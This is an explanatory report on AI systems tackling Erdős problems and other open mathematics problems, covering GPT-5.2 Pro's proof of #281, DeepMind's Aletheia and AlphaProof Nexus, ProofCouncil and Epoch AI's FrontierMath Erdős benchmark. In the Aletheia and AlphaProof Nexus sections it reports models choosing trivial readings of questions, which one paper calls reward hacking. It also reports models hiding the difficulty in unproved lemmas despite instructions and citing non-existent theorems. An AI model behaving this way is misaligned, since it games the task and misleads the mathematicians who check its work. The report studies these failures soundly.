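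The forecasting errors were especially large in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a proof in Lean. According to *From Solvers to Research*, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which oversees the prize, then described the problem as "apparently" settled and said it would not hurry its evaluation. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. Todd had also predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. The score had reached 94 per cent by September.

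Reporting bias of the kind Tao described cannot easily explain the FrontierMath result. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of problems that a model solves, so a failure lowers the score even if nobody reports it. The forecasters also made many of these predictions before the Erdős announcements of January 2026 could influence them.

Todd's evidence is also limited here because it concerns how fast people expected AI to improve. Nobody had asked these forecasters how often GPT-5.2 Pro solved an Erdős problem. The same person could have overestimated the model's success rate in January and underestimated what its successors would do by September. Correcting the first mistake might have made the second worse, since people could easily take a true rate of 1 or 2 per cent as a sign that success was decades away.

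Todd admits to a version of that error. When making the earlier forecasts, Todd had not fully appreciated that, on the kind of curve AI progress has followed, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a benchmark is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. Five doublings are enough to go from 1.5 to 48 per cent.

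## Did GPT-5.2 Pro solve Erdős problem #281?

Successes can also be hard to count, even when everyone agrees that a proof is correct. On 17 January 2026, the researcher Neel Somani gave problem #281 to GPT-5.2 Pro and received a correct proof. Tao recorded it as "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" so far of an AI solving an open problem. A commenter soon noticed that two theorems, both in print by 1966, already settled the question.

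### The problem

Erdős and Ronald Graham posed #281 in 1980. It concerns residue classes, which are sets of integers that leave the same remainder when divided by a given number, the modulus. The modulus 3 has three classes, one of which contains 1, 4, 7, 10 and so on. If someone chooses one class for each modulus in an infinite list of different moduli, the choice covers every integer that belongs to at least one of the chosen classes.

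For some lists of moduli n₁ < n₂ < …, every choice of classes a₁ (mod n₁), a₂ (mod n₂), … leaves uncovered a set of integers of density 0 (a vanishing share of all integers). Erdős and Graham asked whether the first few classes must then always cover nearly all integers. In the exact version on Bloom's site, the question is whether for every ε > 0 there must be a number k, the same for every choice of classes, such that the first k classes leave a density below ε uncovered. Mathematicians call such a bound uniform.

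The primes are an easy case. Any class modulo 2 leaves half of the integers uncovered. A class modulo 3 leaves two thirds of those, and a class modulo 5 leaves four fifths of the rest, so the first three primes leave 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 = 4/15 of the integers uncovered. The choice of classes does not affect this share because the primes have no common factors. The first ten primes leave about 15.8 per cent. The share tends to zero very slowly, and getting it below 1 per cent takes all the primes up to roughly 2 × 10²⁴.

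When moduli share factors, the choice of classes affects what fraction of the integers is left uncovered. With the moduli 2 and 4, choosing the even numbers and the multiples of 4 leaves half of the integers uncovered, because every multiple of 4 is already even. Replacing the multiples of 4 with the numbers that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 reduces the uncovered fraction to a quarter. With the moduli 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, choosing the multiples of each modulus leaves all the odd numbers uncovered, so this list does not meet Erdős and Graham's condition.

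The density of the uncovered set can stay well above zero at every finite stage, even if the set left at the end has density zero. With the moduli 4, 16, 64 and so on, for example, we can go through the integers in the order 0, 1, −1, 2, −2, … and give each modulus the class that contains the next integer. Every integer is eventually covered, but the first k classes together cover at most 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 of the integers, so at least two thirds remain uncovered at every finite stage. These moduli don't meet the condition in #281, since choosing the multiples of each would leave three quarters of the integers uncovered. A proof of #281 therefore has to use the condition to exclude this behaviour.

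### How the proof works

GPT-5.2 Pro avoided the difficulty by working in a larger number system, the profinite integers. A profinite integer is a list of remainders, one for every modulus, that are consistent with each other. For example, if the remainder for the modulus 12 is 7, the remainder for the modulus 4 must be 3. Every ordinary integer gives such a list, but many other such lists come from no ordinary integer.

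Haar measure assigns sizes to sets of profinite integers. The whole system has size 1, shifting a set leaves its size unchanged, and each residue class for a modulus n has size 1/n. After any finite number of moduli, the measure of the uncovered profinite integers therefore equals the density of the uncovered ordinary integers. If a set shrinks step by step, its measure always tends to the measure of what is left at the end, which need not be true of density.

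Fix one choice of classes, and let B be the set of profinite integers that lie in none of the classes. The proof has to show that B has measure zero. Suppose instead that its measure is some b > 0. Birkhoff's ergodic theorem, applied to repeatedly adding 1, shows that for almost every starting point x, the share of the numbers x + 1, x + 2, x + 3, … that lie in B tends to b.

For such an x, the number x + m avoids the class aᵢ exactly when the ordinary integer m avoids the class aᵢ − x. Subtracting x from every class gives a new choice of classes, which leaves a set of ordinary integers of density b uncovered. The condition in the problem requires every choice to leave density zero, so b must be zero. In the example with powers of 4, the original choice covers all the ordinary integers, but almost every shifted version leaves at least two thirds of them uncovered.

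For each choice of classes, the uncovered share tends to zero as k grows. But one choice might need a thousand moduli to get below ε and another a million, with no upper limit that holds for every choice. Dini's theorem rules this out. If continuous functions on a compact space decrease at every point to a continuous limit, they converge to it uniformly. Here, each point of the space is a choice of classes. The space is compact because each modulus offers only finitely many classes, and the uncovered share after k moduli is continuous because it depends only on the first k classes chosen.

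The last step also has a more direct explanation. Each modulus has only finitely many options, so if for every k some choice left at least ε uncovered, one could build a single infinite choice that left at least ε uncovered at every stage. The previous step already rules out such a choice.

Okonkwo reports in *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture* that Tao described the model's argument as a variant of the Furstenberg correspondence principle. This principle is a standard way to turn questions about sets of integers into questions in ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave under a repeated operation. Its proof relied more heavily on Birkhoff's theorem than such arguments usually do.

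### How people checked it

Tao checked the proof by translating it into combinatorial terms. He replaced Birkhoff's theorem with the Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality, which limits how many starting points can have an unusually high average over an interval of any length. He worked through the derivation again with this change, and it held. This is stronger evidence than a line-by-line reading, because the translation would probably have exposed an error hidden by the language of profinite integers.

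Tao was more impressed by the absence of errors than by the method. In the discussion on the problem's page, he wrote that the main danger was making mistakes with "interchanges of limits or quantifiers", and that earlier generations of language models would almost certainly have made them. The example with powers of 4 shows what can go wrong if one exchanges a limit with a density. It is also easy in this problem to slip from "for every choice there is a k" to the stronger claim "there is a k that works for every choice".

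DeepSeek did make the first of these mistakes when someone gave it the same prompt. It took much less time than the 41 minutes GPT-5.2 Pro had needed, and its short proof assumed that the density of the final uncovered set equals the limit of the densities along the way. The user asked Anthropic's Opus to compare the two proofs, and Opus responded that they were equivalent. Another reader then gave a counterexample to DeepSeek's assumption.

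Okonkwo also reports that Gemini 3 Pro approved the proof and that a researcher had GPT-5.2 Pro examine it repeatedly. GPT-5.2 Pro found one gap, in the second step, and proposed to fill it with Fatou's lemma, an inequality between the measure of a limit and the limit of the measures. Tao objected that the inequality pointed the wrong way, a mistake he had seen many times while teaching graduate measure theory. But the lemma applied to the complement of the set in question, which reverses the direction, so the repair worked. Even a leading expert could misjudge such a detail at first, and a check by a second model was clearly not enough.

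Tao judged the problem "safely within reach of a competent combinatorial ergodic theorist", though transferring it to that setting would take some thought. The people who had looked at it were mostly experts in probabilistic combinatorics and covering congruences, which turned out not to be quite the right expertise. He thought Erdős and Graham surely knew of Birkhoff's theorem and the maximal inequality but would not instinctively have used them on a question like this.

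### The two older theorems

A user of Bloom's site called KoishiChan then found a much shorter proof. It begins with a theorem that Harold Davenport and Erdős published in 1936 about the integers that are multiples of at least one number on a list. If the set of these integers has a density, it equals the limit, as k grows, of the density of the multiples of the first k numbers. The behaviour in the example with powers of 4 therefore cannot occur when every chosen class consists of the multiples of its modulus. The condition in #281 guarantees that the integers outside all these classes have density zero, so the density of the integers outside the first k classes must tend to zero.

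That deals with one choice of classes, and a theorem by Rogers extends the result to all the others. Kucheriaviy (2026) states the theorem in *An Analogue of Rogers' Theorem on Sieving in Commutative Rings*: if one starts with the multiples of finitely many moduli and shifts each set by any amount, the density of the integers they cover together cannot fall. For example, the multiples of 2 and 4 together cover half of the integers, and shifting the multiples of 4 by 1 raises this to three quarters. So if the first k moduli leave a density of less than ε uncovered when one chooses the multiples, they do so for every other choice, and the answer to #281 is yes.

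This argument also proves slightly more than Erdős and Graham asked for, because it uses their condition for only one choice of classes, the multiples. GPT-5.2 Pro's proof needs the condition for the shifted choices as well.

Rogers' theorem is less obvious than it may sound, because the corresponding statement is false for pairs of integers. The pairs (x, y) with x even, those with y even, and those with x + y even together cover every pair, because two odd numbers have an even sum. Shifting the third set to the pairs with x + y odd leaves the pairs of two odd numbers uncovered, so the coverage falls to three quarters. Kucheriaviy uses a general version of this example to determine which number systems the theorem holds in.

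The theorem was also obscure. Heini Halberstam and Klaus Roth included it in their 1966 book *Sequences* and noted in a footnote that Rogers had communicated it to them but had not published it. In a blog post of 19 January 2026, Tao reported that he could find only three later citations and no copy of the result online, which might explain why AI tools missed it. But Kucheriaviy points out that R. J. Simpson independently proved an equivalent result in a 1986 paper on covering the integers with arithmetic progressions.

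Oddly, Erdős asked the question in 1980 even though his own 1936 theorem contained half of the answer. Tao wrote to the French mathematician Gérald Tenenbaum, who confirmed that the two theorems settle the problem and speculated that somebody had altered its wording. No other version has been found. Tao thought it possible that Erdős did not remember Rogers' theorem. Five specialists who solved Erdős problem #2 in 2007 had not known that theorem either, and mentioned it only after Tenenbaum told them about it. The discussion of #281 has since made Rogers' theorem better known, and Kucheriaviy credits Tao's blog post with inspiring the March 2026 paper.

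### A first solution or a rediscovery?

After the older theorems were found, Tao moved #281 to the part of his wiki for AI results with comparable earlier literature. He added that the new proof was still "rather different" from the earlier one. The proof remained correct, but it no longer counted as a first solution.

The two proofs differ, which is good evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro did not simply recall the older solution. Earlier proofs may still have influenced the answer, as The Decoder notes. The model's training text could contain a similar ergodic argument, but nobody in the discussion pointed to one.

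It is also debatable whether anyone had solved #281 before. Erdős had already published a resolution of #333, the problem Barreto and Price announced at Christmas. For #281, the literature contained two theorems that together imply the answer, but there is no sign that anyone had combined them for this purpose before KoishiChan, who did so after GPT-5.2 Pro's proof was public. The model may therefore have written the first complete answer to Erdős and Graham's question. But mathematicians usually treat an immediate consequence of published theorems as known, even if no one has written it down.

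Problem #281 is a fairly convincing success as a test of whether a model can prove something without an existing solution to copy, but it should not count towards the number of questions whose answers were beyond the existing literature. Ivanisvili and Seven's database still marked it as unresolved around the time of the announcement.

Feng and colleagues classify #281 inconsistently in their January 2026 study. The text lists it among four problems for which AI-assisted work turned out to be "redundant with the literature". The table of novel autonomous results includes it as one of eight full resolutions, although the caption excludes independent rediscoveries. The revision of 5 February kept both statements and added a footnote saying that the AI's solution is distinct from the earlier one. That difference may be a reason to keep #281 in the table rather than reduce the total to seven,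 but a distinct proof can still be a rediscovery by the paper's own definition.

Another entry in the same table makes the boundary seem even less clear. Feng and colleagues class #652 as an autonomous resolution even though its solution follows immediately from published results. Their own AI system identified that connection, whereas for #281 a person identified the link to published results after the model had found a different proof.

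## How often did AI succeed when a whole list of problems was tried?

Feng and colleagues also counted failures in the study in which they classified #281 and #652. From 2 to 9 December 2025, they ran a Google DeepMind system called Aletheia on all 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. A companion paper, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), gives reporting bias as the reason for the study. Two other teams have since published totals for whole lists that they tried with newer models. Across the three projects, the success rate ranges from 0.3 to 24 per cent, depending on the list, the system and the definition of success.

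### From 700 problems to 13 answers

Google DeepMind built Aletheia on Gemini Deep Think. One part writes a solution, a second part looks for errors and a third revises the text. The cycle repeats until the second part approves the solution or the system reaches a preset limit. All three work in ordinary mathematical prose and can search the web.

The designers separated the checker from the writer because the model often found flaws in a finished proof that it had missed while writing it. They suggest this may happen because training encourages a model to guess or bluff, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a false conclusion look better supported than it is.

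The checker approved 212 of the 700 answers. A team of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant fields, then quickly narrowed these to 27 candidates, accepting some risk of mistakes. A smaller group of specialists examined the 27 and consulted outsiders when a proof was correct but might not be new.

In the final count, 12 of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 addressed the question Erdős meant. The first group of mathematicians must therefore have set aside many answers that were technically correct but did not address that question.

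| Outcome | Problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| New solution to the whole problem | #652, #1051 | 2 |
| New solution to part of the problem | #654, #1040 | 2 |
| Rediscovery of an earlier solution | #397, #659, #935, #1089 | 4 |
| Published solution found by Aletheia | #333, #591, #705, #992, #1105 | 5 |

These figures are from the revision of 5 February 2026. The January version counted five new results, two full and three partial. The third partial result was for #935, where Aletheia had answered one of three questions with an argument that turned out to be well known to experts.

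### Several possible success rates

| Calculation | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 700 | 1.9% | Correct answers to the intended question, including published solutions |
| 8 of 700 | 1.1% | Problems for which Aletheia produced its own argument, new or not |
| 5 of 700 | 0.7% | New results, full or partial, as counted in January |
| 4 of 700 | 0.6% | New results after the February revision |
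| 2 of 700 | 0.3% | New solutions to whole problems |
| 13 of 200 | 6.5% | Meaningful answers among those that the checker approved and people could grade |

The first rate, 13 out of 700, falls within Tao's estimate of one to two per cent, but it counts both proofs and solutions found in the literature. For five of the 13 problems, Aletheia located a published solution and proved nothing new. *From Solvers to Research* cites the study itself as an example of separating contributions that involve existing literature from other forms of progress.

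Eight out of 700 is probably the figure that best measures Aletheia's ability to produce a proof. It stayed the same when #935 changed category, and it will not fall if somebody finds an old paper that solves #654. It could still be too high if Aletheia learned some of the arguments from its training text.

The rate for whole problems depends on two answers, and a strict grader could have rejected both. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to #1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth thought that citing "standard comparison theorems" was too vague, and the five still disagreed after a debate. Feng and colleagues therefore published an answer from another run. For #652, Aletheia cited a theorem that Feng and colleagues could not find and gave the wrong exponents for a similar one, which they corrected.

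The last rate, 6.5 per cent, can help a mathematician decide whether to read an answer that Aletheia's checker has approved, since about one in fifteen of those answers was meaningful. The rate does not measure success across the whole list, because it leaves out the 488 problems for which the checker approved nothing. The human graders did not assess the answers it rejected, so every row of the table omits any correct proofs among them.

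All these rates are for a system from December 2025. According to the companion paper, its base model was substantially weaker than the one Google DeepMind had by January 2026.

### A new proof

In #1051, Erdős and Graham asked whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational when the whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < … grow extremely fast. The condition is that, for some constant c > 1, aₙ is eventually at least c raised to the power 2ⁿ, as in the sequence 4, 16, 256, 65,536, ….

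Aletheia proved that it must. Suppose the sum were a fraction p/q, and let P be the product of a₁ to aₙ. The denominators of the first n − 1 terms all divide P, so subtracting those terms from the sum and multiplying the remainder by qP gives a positive whole number. The remainder must therefore be at least 1/(qP).

If the sum is a fraction, the sequence must also grow regularly, with aₙ growing roughly like L to the power 2ⁿ for some fixed L > 1. P then grows roughly like L to the power 2 × 2ⁿ. But the remainder shrinks roughly like 1 divided by L to the power 3 × 2ⁿ, because its largest term is 1/(aₙaₙ₊₁). For large n, the remainder is therefore smaller than 1/(qP), which is a contradiction.

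Feng and colleagues tentatively call this an early example of an AI system autonomously solving a slightly non-trivial Erdős problem of mild wider interest. The proof uses a classical method, but they found no earlier human argument that seemed to have inspired it directly.

The result is almost certainly correct. Barreto, a co-author of the study, wrote the solution in Lean, and he and four other mathematicians generalised it with help from Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think. *LeanMarathon* (2026), which tests a system for translating research papers into Lean, reports a complete formal version of the generalisation, with 8,513 lines of code and 111 lemmas and theorems.

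### Rediscovery and "subconscious plagiarism"

Problem #1089 concerns the smallest number of points in d-dimensional space that guarantees at least n different distances. In the plane, for example, three points can all be the same distance apart but four cannot, so four points guarantee two distances. Erdős asked whether the smallest number, divided by d to the power n − 1, approaches a limit as d grows. Aletheia correctly answered that it does and that for n ≥ 2 the limit is 1/(n − 1)!.

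The human experts eventually found the same answer in the offhand remark from the 1981 paper. Aletheia's reasoning log contains no sign that it opened that paper, but it does contain many references to a 1983 sequel. Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which an AI reproduces something from its training text without attribution.

They classify #1089 as a rediscovery because they could only check whether Aletheia had taken the solution directly from a source during the run. They could not tell from the log whether the model had learned the solution in training, perhaps from a later paper that repeated the result.

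The number of apparently new results peaked at nine. It fell as the team searched the literature, again when they showed the solutions privately to outside experts, and again after publication. None of these reductions came from a mathematical error. Searching the literature was harder than checking the proofs, partly because a proof has a limited number of steps, while a search can always miss an earlier solution.

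GPT-5's search in October 2025 covered every problem then marked open. Two months later, Aletheia found published solutions to five problems, and people traced four of Aletheia's own proofs to earlier work. Some of these nine problems may have been added to the list after October. Even so, a note on Bloom's site that an AI model has searched and found nothing is weak evidence that a problem is unsolved. Bloom's page for #1105 already mentioned an unpublished paper that settled half of the question.

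A comparison in the companion paper suggests that Aletheia's design helped most with finding papers. Feng and colleagues gave the 13 problems to Gemini Deep Think without Aletheia's checking and revision system, using the same base model and about twice as much computing. Deep Think solved seven of the eight problems for which Aletheia had produced its own argument, but only one of the five for which Aletheia had found a published solution. The comparison covers only Aletheia's successes, so it leaves out any problem that Deep Think could solve and Aletheia could not.

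### Correct answers to the wrong question

The other 50 of the 63 technically correct answers solved their problems only on a technicality. In some cases, Bloom or Erdős had left a condition out of the problem statement or copied something incorrectly. More often, Aletheia chose the wrong meaning of an ambiguous term, such as "convolution", which refers to two different operations in number theory. Bloom's site explains its conventions, but nobody had given Aletheia that information.

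Some of these failures therefore reflect how people set up the test. But the companion paper reports that when a question is ambiguous, the model tends to choose the easiest interpretation, even if an expert would see at once that nobody intended it. The paper compares this to "reward hacking", in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

A technicality can still involve serious mathematics, as #75 shows. The problem concerns networks of points, with some pairs joined by lines, coloured so that joined points always have different colours. Erdős asked whether a network could need ℵ₁ colours even though each of its large finite parts contains many points with no lines between them. Here ℵ₁ is the smallest infinite number larger than the count of the whole numbers, and "many" means more than n^(1−ε) points in a part with n points, however small ε is.

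Aletheia answered yes, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. The theorem gives a network that needs ℵ₁ colours, although its finite parts need only a few unless they are enormous. The network can be chosen so that any part with n points needs at most about log log n colours. Some colour must then appear on roughly n/(log log n) points, no two of which are joined, and this is more than the problem requires.

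After consulting outside experts, Feng and colleagues discovered that #75 as listed was not the problem Erdős had intended. Bloom had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper, but Erdős had misstated the question there. Feng and colleagues' corrected wording of a stronger version limits the whole network to ℵ₁ points. They left #75 out of the 13, although the solution was correct and the problem non-trivial.

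### The experts' time and Tao's advice

The paper credits 18 of its 24 authors with mathematical contributions. Aletheia finished its run in about a week, but the first round of human filtering lasted until about 21 December, and the specialists' work came after that.

On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues emphasised how many answers were flawed or merely technical. They add that claims about AI "accelerating science" usually rest on cases where it saved time. A fair calculation would also include the hours people spend checking bad proofs, correcting subtle errors and searching for possible plagiarism.

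Their main conclusion is that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty. They think the right expert could easily have answered any of them, except possibly #1051. None of the four new results would justify a research paper by itself, and some are at the level of a student exercise.

The nine earlier solutions support this conclusion for the 13 problems but not for the remaining 687, because a system that can solve only easy problems will produce a list of easy solutions however hard the other problems are.

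### AlphaProof Nexus and proofs in Lean

Another Google DeepMind team avoided most of the checking by accepting only proofs in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) describe their system, AlphaProof Nexus, and its results on all 353 open Erdős statements then available in Formal Conjectures, a public collection of problems translated into Lean.

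The system starts with a Lean file that contains the statement and the word "sorry" where the proof should be. Lean accepts "sorry" as a placeholder for a missing argument. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file, runs Lean after each turn, and uses any error messages to guide the next edit. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the model writes a note on what it has learned, and a new session continues from there.

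The full version runs several of these processes together and stores their unfinished proofs in a shared collection. A cheaper model compares them and gives them ratings like those of chess players, to help decide which to develop further. The system can also send a small gap in a proof to AlphaProof, an older program that Google DeepMind trained on olympiad-level problems. AlphaProof may return a proof, show that the missing claim is false, or fail. The team stopped work on a problem after 3,000 sessions without a proof.

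AlphaProof Nexus proved nine of the 353 statements, or 2.5 per cent. After each success, experts on the team confirmed that the Lean version matched the original conjecture.

The nine statements come from seven numbered problems, because two parts of #12 and two parts of #741 count separately. The statement for #26 is a more general variant that Erdős did not pose, which leaves at most six of his own problems. The 353 are also statements and may include several parts of other problems, so dividing six or seven by 353 would not give a rate per problem.

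The wording of problems caused trouble even with Lean. Problem #125 asks whether the sums a + b make up a positive share of all whole numbers, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. The original problem referred simply to "density", and AlphaProof Nexus found a proof for the ordinary meaning of that word. After the problem was amended to "lower density", the smallest share that keeps recurring as one counts higher, the system solved that version too, proving that the lower density is zero. The wording of one part of #741 needed a similar correction.

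Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated unfinished proofs for a random sample of the unsolved problems. The system often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem in a slightly different form, even when the prompt told it not to. In other cases it relied on supposedly known theorems that did not exist. Both faults would have been harder to recognise in prose than in Lean, which leaves the gap visible.

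The team also tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Gemini translated them into Lean, and AlphaProof Nexus first had to confirm that each formal definition produced the correct opening terms of its sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures that, according to a manual review, were correctly translated and previously unproved. The success rate was 8.9 per cent, but it may be higher for correctly translated conjectures, because some of the 492 translations could be faulty.

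### What a solution cost

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost of AlphaProof Nexus at a few hundred dollars per problem, but this figure covers only the problems it solved. They acknowledge that running it on the whole list to find the solvable problems was a significant expense. If every attempt had cost $300, the 353 attempts would have cost about $106,000, or almost $12,000 for each of the nine proofs. Unsuccessful attempts may well have cost more than successful ones, since they ran until they reached the limit.

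A simpler version, without the shared collection or AlphaProof, later also solved all nine. The team ran it 100 times on each problem, and individual runs often failed. Compared with the simpler version, the full version was two to five times cheaper on #125 and #138 but only about half as cost-efficient on most of the others. Nobody ran the simpler version on the 344 unsolved statements, so its success rate for the whole list is unknown.

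### ProofCouncil and problems from working mathematicians

For comparison, *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system mostly on problems from outside the Erdős list. The team, which includes Liam Price, asked the mathematics department at ETH Zurich and a few researchers elsewhere for open problems they wanted an AI system to try. They collected 30 and added three Erdős problems. The people who supplied the 30 problems judged the answers.

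Their system, also called ProofCouncil, uses GPT-5.5 Pro as both author and critic. The author can also consult a group of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or ask another agent to run calculations. By default the critic remembers earlier drafts, which can make it too lenient, so the system returns a proof as a solution only if a fresh critic with no memory of them also accepts it.

By July 2026, the team had received reviews of 21 answers.

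| Verdict of the person who supplied the problem | Answers |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Promising, but not yet fully verified | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No errors, but little progress | 4 |
| Solved an easier problem by misreading the question | 2 |

Five complete solutions out of 21 is a success rate of 24 per cent. Over all 30 problems, the rate could be as low as 17 per cent, if none of the unconfirmed answers is a full solution, or as high as 53 per cent, if all of them are.

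Reviewers found no false proofs among the answers that claimed to solve the stated problem, whereas more than two thirds of Aletheia's graded answers were fundamentally flawed. Both systems sometimes answered an easier question than the intended one. A separate critic does little to prevent this, because it interprets the problem the same way as the answer's author.

These judges had an advantage over the people who graded Aletheia's answers, because they knew exactly what they had meant to ask. They had also chosen the problems, and may have preferred questions that seemed within reach. The team improved ProofCouncil between runs, and technical errors affected three of the problems, so the results do not describe one fixed system. Other mathematicians can't check the solutions, because the team leaves it to the people who supplied the problems to publish them.

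ProofCouncil cost about $213 per attempted problem, or roughly $7,000 for all 33. That is about $1,400 for each of the five confirmed solutions.

The system also took part in the second batch of First Proof, where referees judged its answers to six of the ten problems correct or needing only minor revisions. Its AI critic had rejected every draft of one of those six answers. On another problem, it accepted a proof that the referees rejected.

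### Comparing the three projects

| System | Date | Tried | Successes | Definition of success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | December 2025 | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | New solution to all or part of the intended problem | 0.6% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | May 2026 | 353 Erdős statements | 9 | Lean proof of a statement that experts considered faithful | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | May 2026 | 492 conjectures about integer sequences | 44 | Lean proof, with a correct translation and no known earlier proof | 8.9% |
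| ProofCouncil | July 2026 | 30 researchers' problems, 21 reviewed | 5 | Complete solution according to the person who supplied the problem | 24% of those reviewed |

The dates for AlphaProof Nexus and ProofCouncil are publication dates. The success rates rise over time, but much of the increase could come from the choice of problems. AlphaProof Nexus had a success rate of 2.5 per cent on one list and 8.9 per cent on another, and it solved two of four open questions in algebraic geometry.

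The individual problems solved are better evidence of progress than the success rates. None of the seven problems that AlphaProof Nexus fully or partly solved is among Aletheia's 13. Problem #12 dates from 1970 and had been the subject of several papers, so obscurity does not explain why it was still open. Still, Tsoukalas and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that their system could not solve most Erdős problems.

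## What does a test with fixed problems and a fixed budget show?

The three projects used different problems and different budgets, so their success rates can't be used to measure how quickly AI was improving. FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, keeps both the same for every model. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI built it with Bloom, who chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

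### How Bloom chose the conjectures

Bloom had earlier criticised people for treating his whole list as a benchmark, partly because its problems vary so much in difficulty and importance. A simple count of solutions gives an obscure, easy question the same weight as the unit distance problem.

For the benchmark, Bloom went through the 652 open problems and picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting. He required that a solution to any of them, if found by a human, would merit a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field. He set no upper limit on difficulty, and where a problem contained several questions he usually took the hardest. He roughly estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August 2026.

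The selection answers his objection only to the extent that his judgement is right. He calls the selection very personal, and it leans towards his own favourite topics as well as Erdős's. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and a single new insight could conceivably settle all seven.

The 68 conjectures also come from only 65 numbered problems. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, for example, is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, if there is a definite answer. The benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number, and a proof of one would disprove the other two.

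### What the rules are for

In his July lecture, Tao complained of reporting bias, undisclosed costs, unclear human guidance and contamination. Epoch AI added that nobody had systematically compared different models on the same problems. The test has a rule to address each of these faults.

| Fault in earlier evidence | Rule in FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|
| People announce successes but not failures | Epoch AI fixes the list in advance and reports results for all of it |
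| Nobody knows the cost or the number of attempts | Each model gets one attempt, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours |
| Nobody knows how much humans helped | The model works alone, using published software |
| The solution may already be in the literature | Every conjecture was open in August 2026 |
| Different models tried different problems | Every model tries the same conjectures on the same terms |

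The rule against contamination is the least secure, because a problem listed as open may have an overlooked solution. But specialists had worked on most of these problems for decades, so an overlooked solution is much less likely than it would be for an obscure question. Models have no internet access during an attempt, but they can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

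Grading is difficult because an open problem has no answer key. HorizonMath, another benchmark of unsolved problems, avoids this difficulty by using mostly tasks whose answers a program can check, such as a formula or a construction. Most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement. A task that requires a formula or construction is impossible if none exists, and Epoch AI estimates that this is true of 10 to 40 per cent of the tasks in its own earlier benchmark of this kind.

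A model using Lean can settle a false conjecture by disproving it. This matters for Erdős problems, of which mathematicians and AI systems had proved 336 and disproved 139 by mid-October 2026, according to *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

A checking program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the listed statement or its negation. Comparator rechecks every step of the proof in an environment that the model cannot alter. A listed statement could still misrepresent the original problem. Epoch AI took 50 of the statements from Formal Conjectures and had an AI system write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed.

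Formal Conjectures does contain mistakes. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper about a system that writes Lean proofs, describes several. For example, the system "disproved" a version of the Poincaré conjecture because the Lean statement lacked a necessary condition. None of the faulty Erdős statements listed in the paper is among Bloom's 68.

### The first results

Epoch AI first ran five models. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 2.9 per cent. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, resolved none.

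GPT-6 Astra proved #126 for $247. The problem grew out of Erdős's first paper with Paul Turán and concerns how many different primes must divide at least one sum of two members of a set of n numbers. Erdős and Turán had shown that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked for a proof of any faster rate. GPT-6 Astra's attempts showed that the number grows at least as fast as √n. For a million numbers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000, although both bounds involve a constant factor.

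GPT-6 Astra also disproved #74, at a cost of $218. Erdős and two co-authors had suspected that a graph could need infinitely many colours even if every finite part of it becomes two-colourable after very few lines are removed. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours are enough if the permitted number of removals grows slowly enough.

The model disproved #1 during the same run, but Epoch AI did not count the disproof because it cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so the software calculated costs during the run using the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at an apparent $300 had cost between $545 and $572. Epoch AI later recalculated every cost and accepted only solutions within the limit.

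This correction is slightly imperfect because the model could see how much of its budget remained. When it had spent $300, the display showed about $160, and this error may have changed how it paced its work. With the mistaken limit, the score would have been 3 out of 68, or 4.4 per cent.

At $300 each, the 66 failures would have cost $19,800. The two solutions add $465, for a total of about $20,300, or roughly $10,000 per resolved conjecture. The actual run must have cost more, probably around $37,000, because most attempts continued well past the intended limit.

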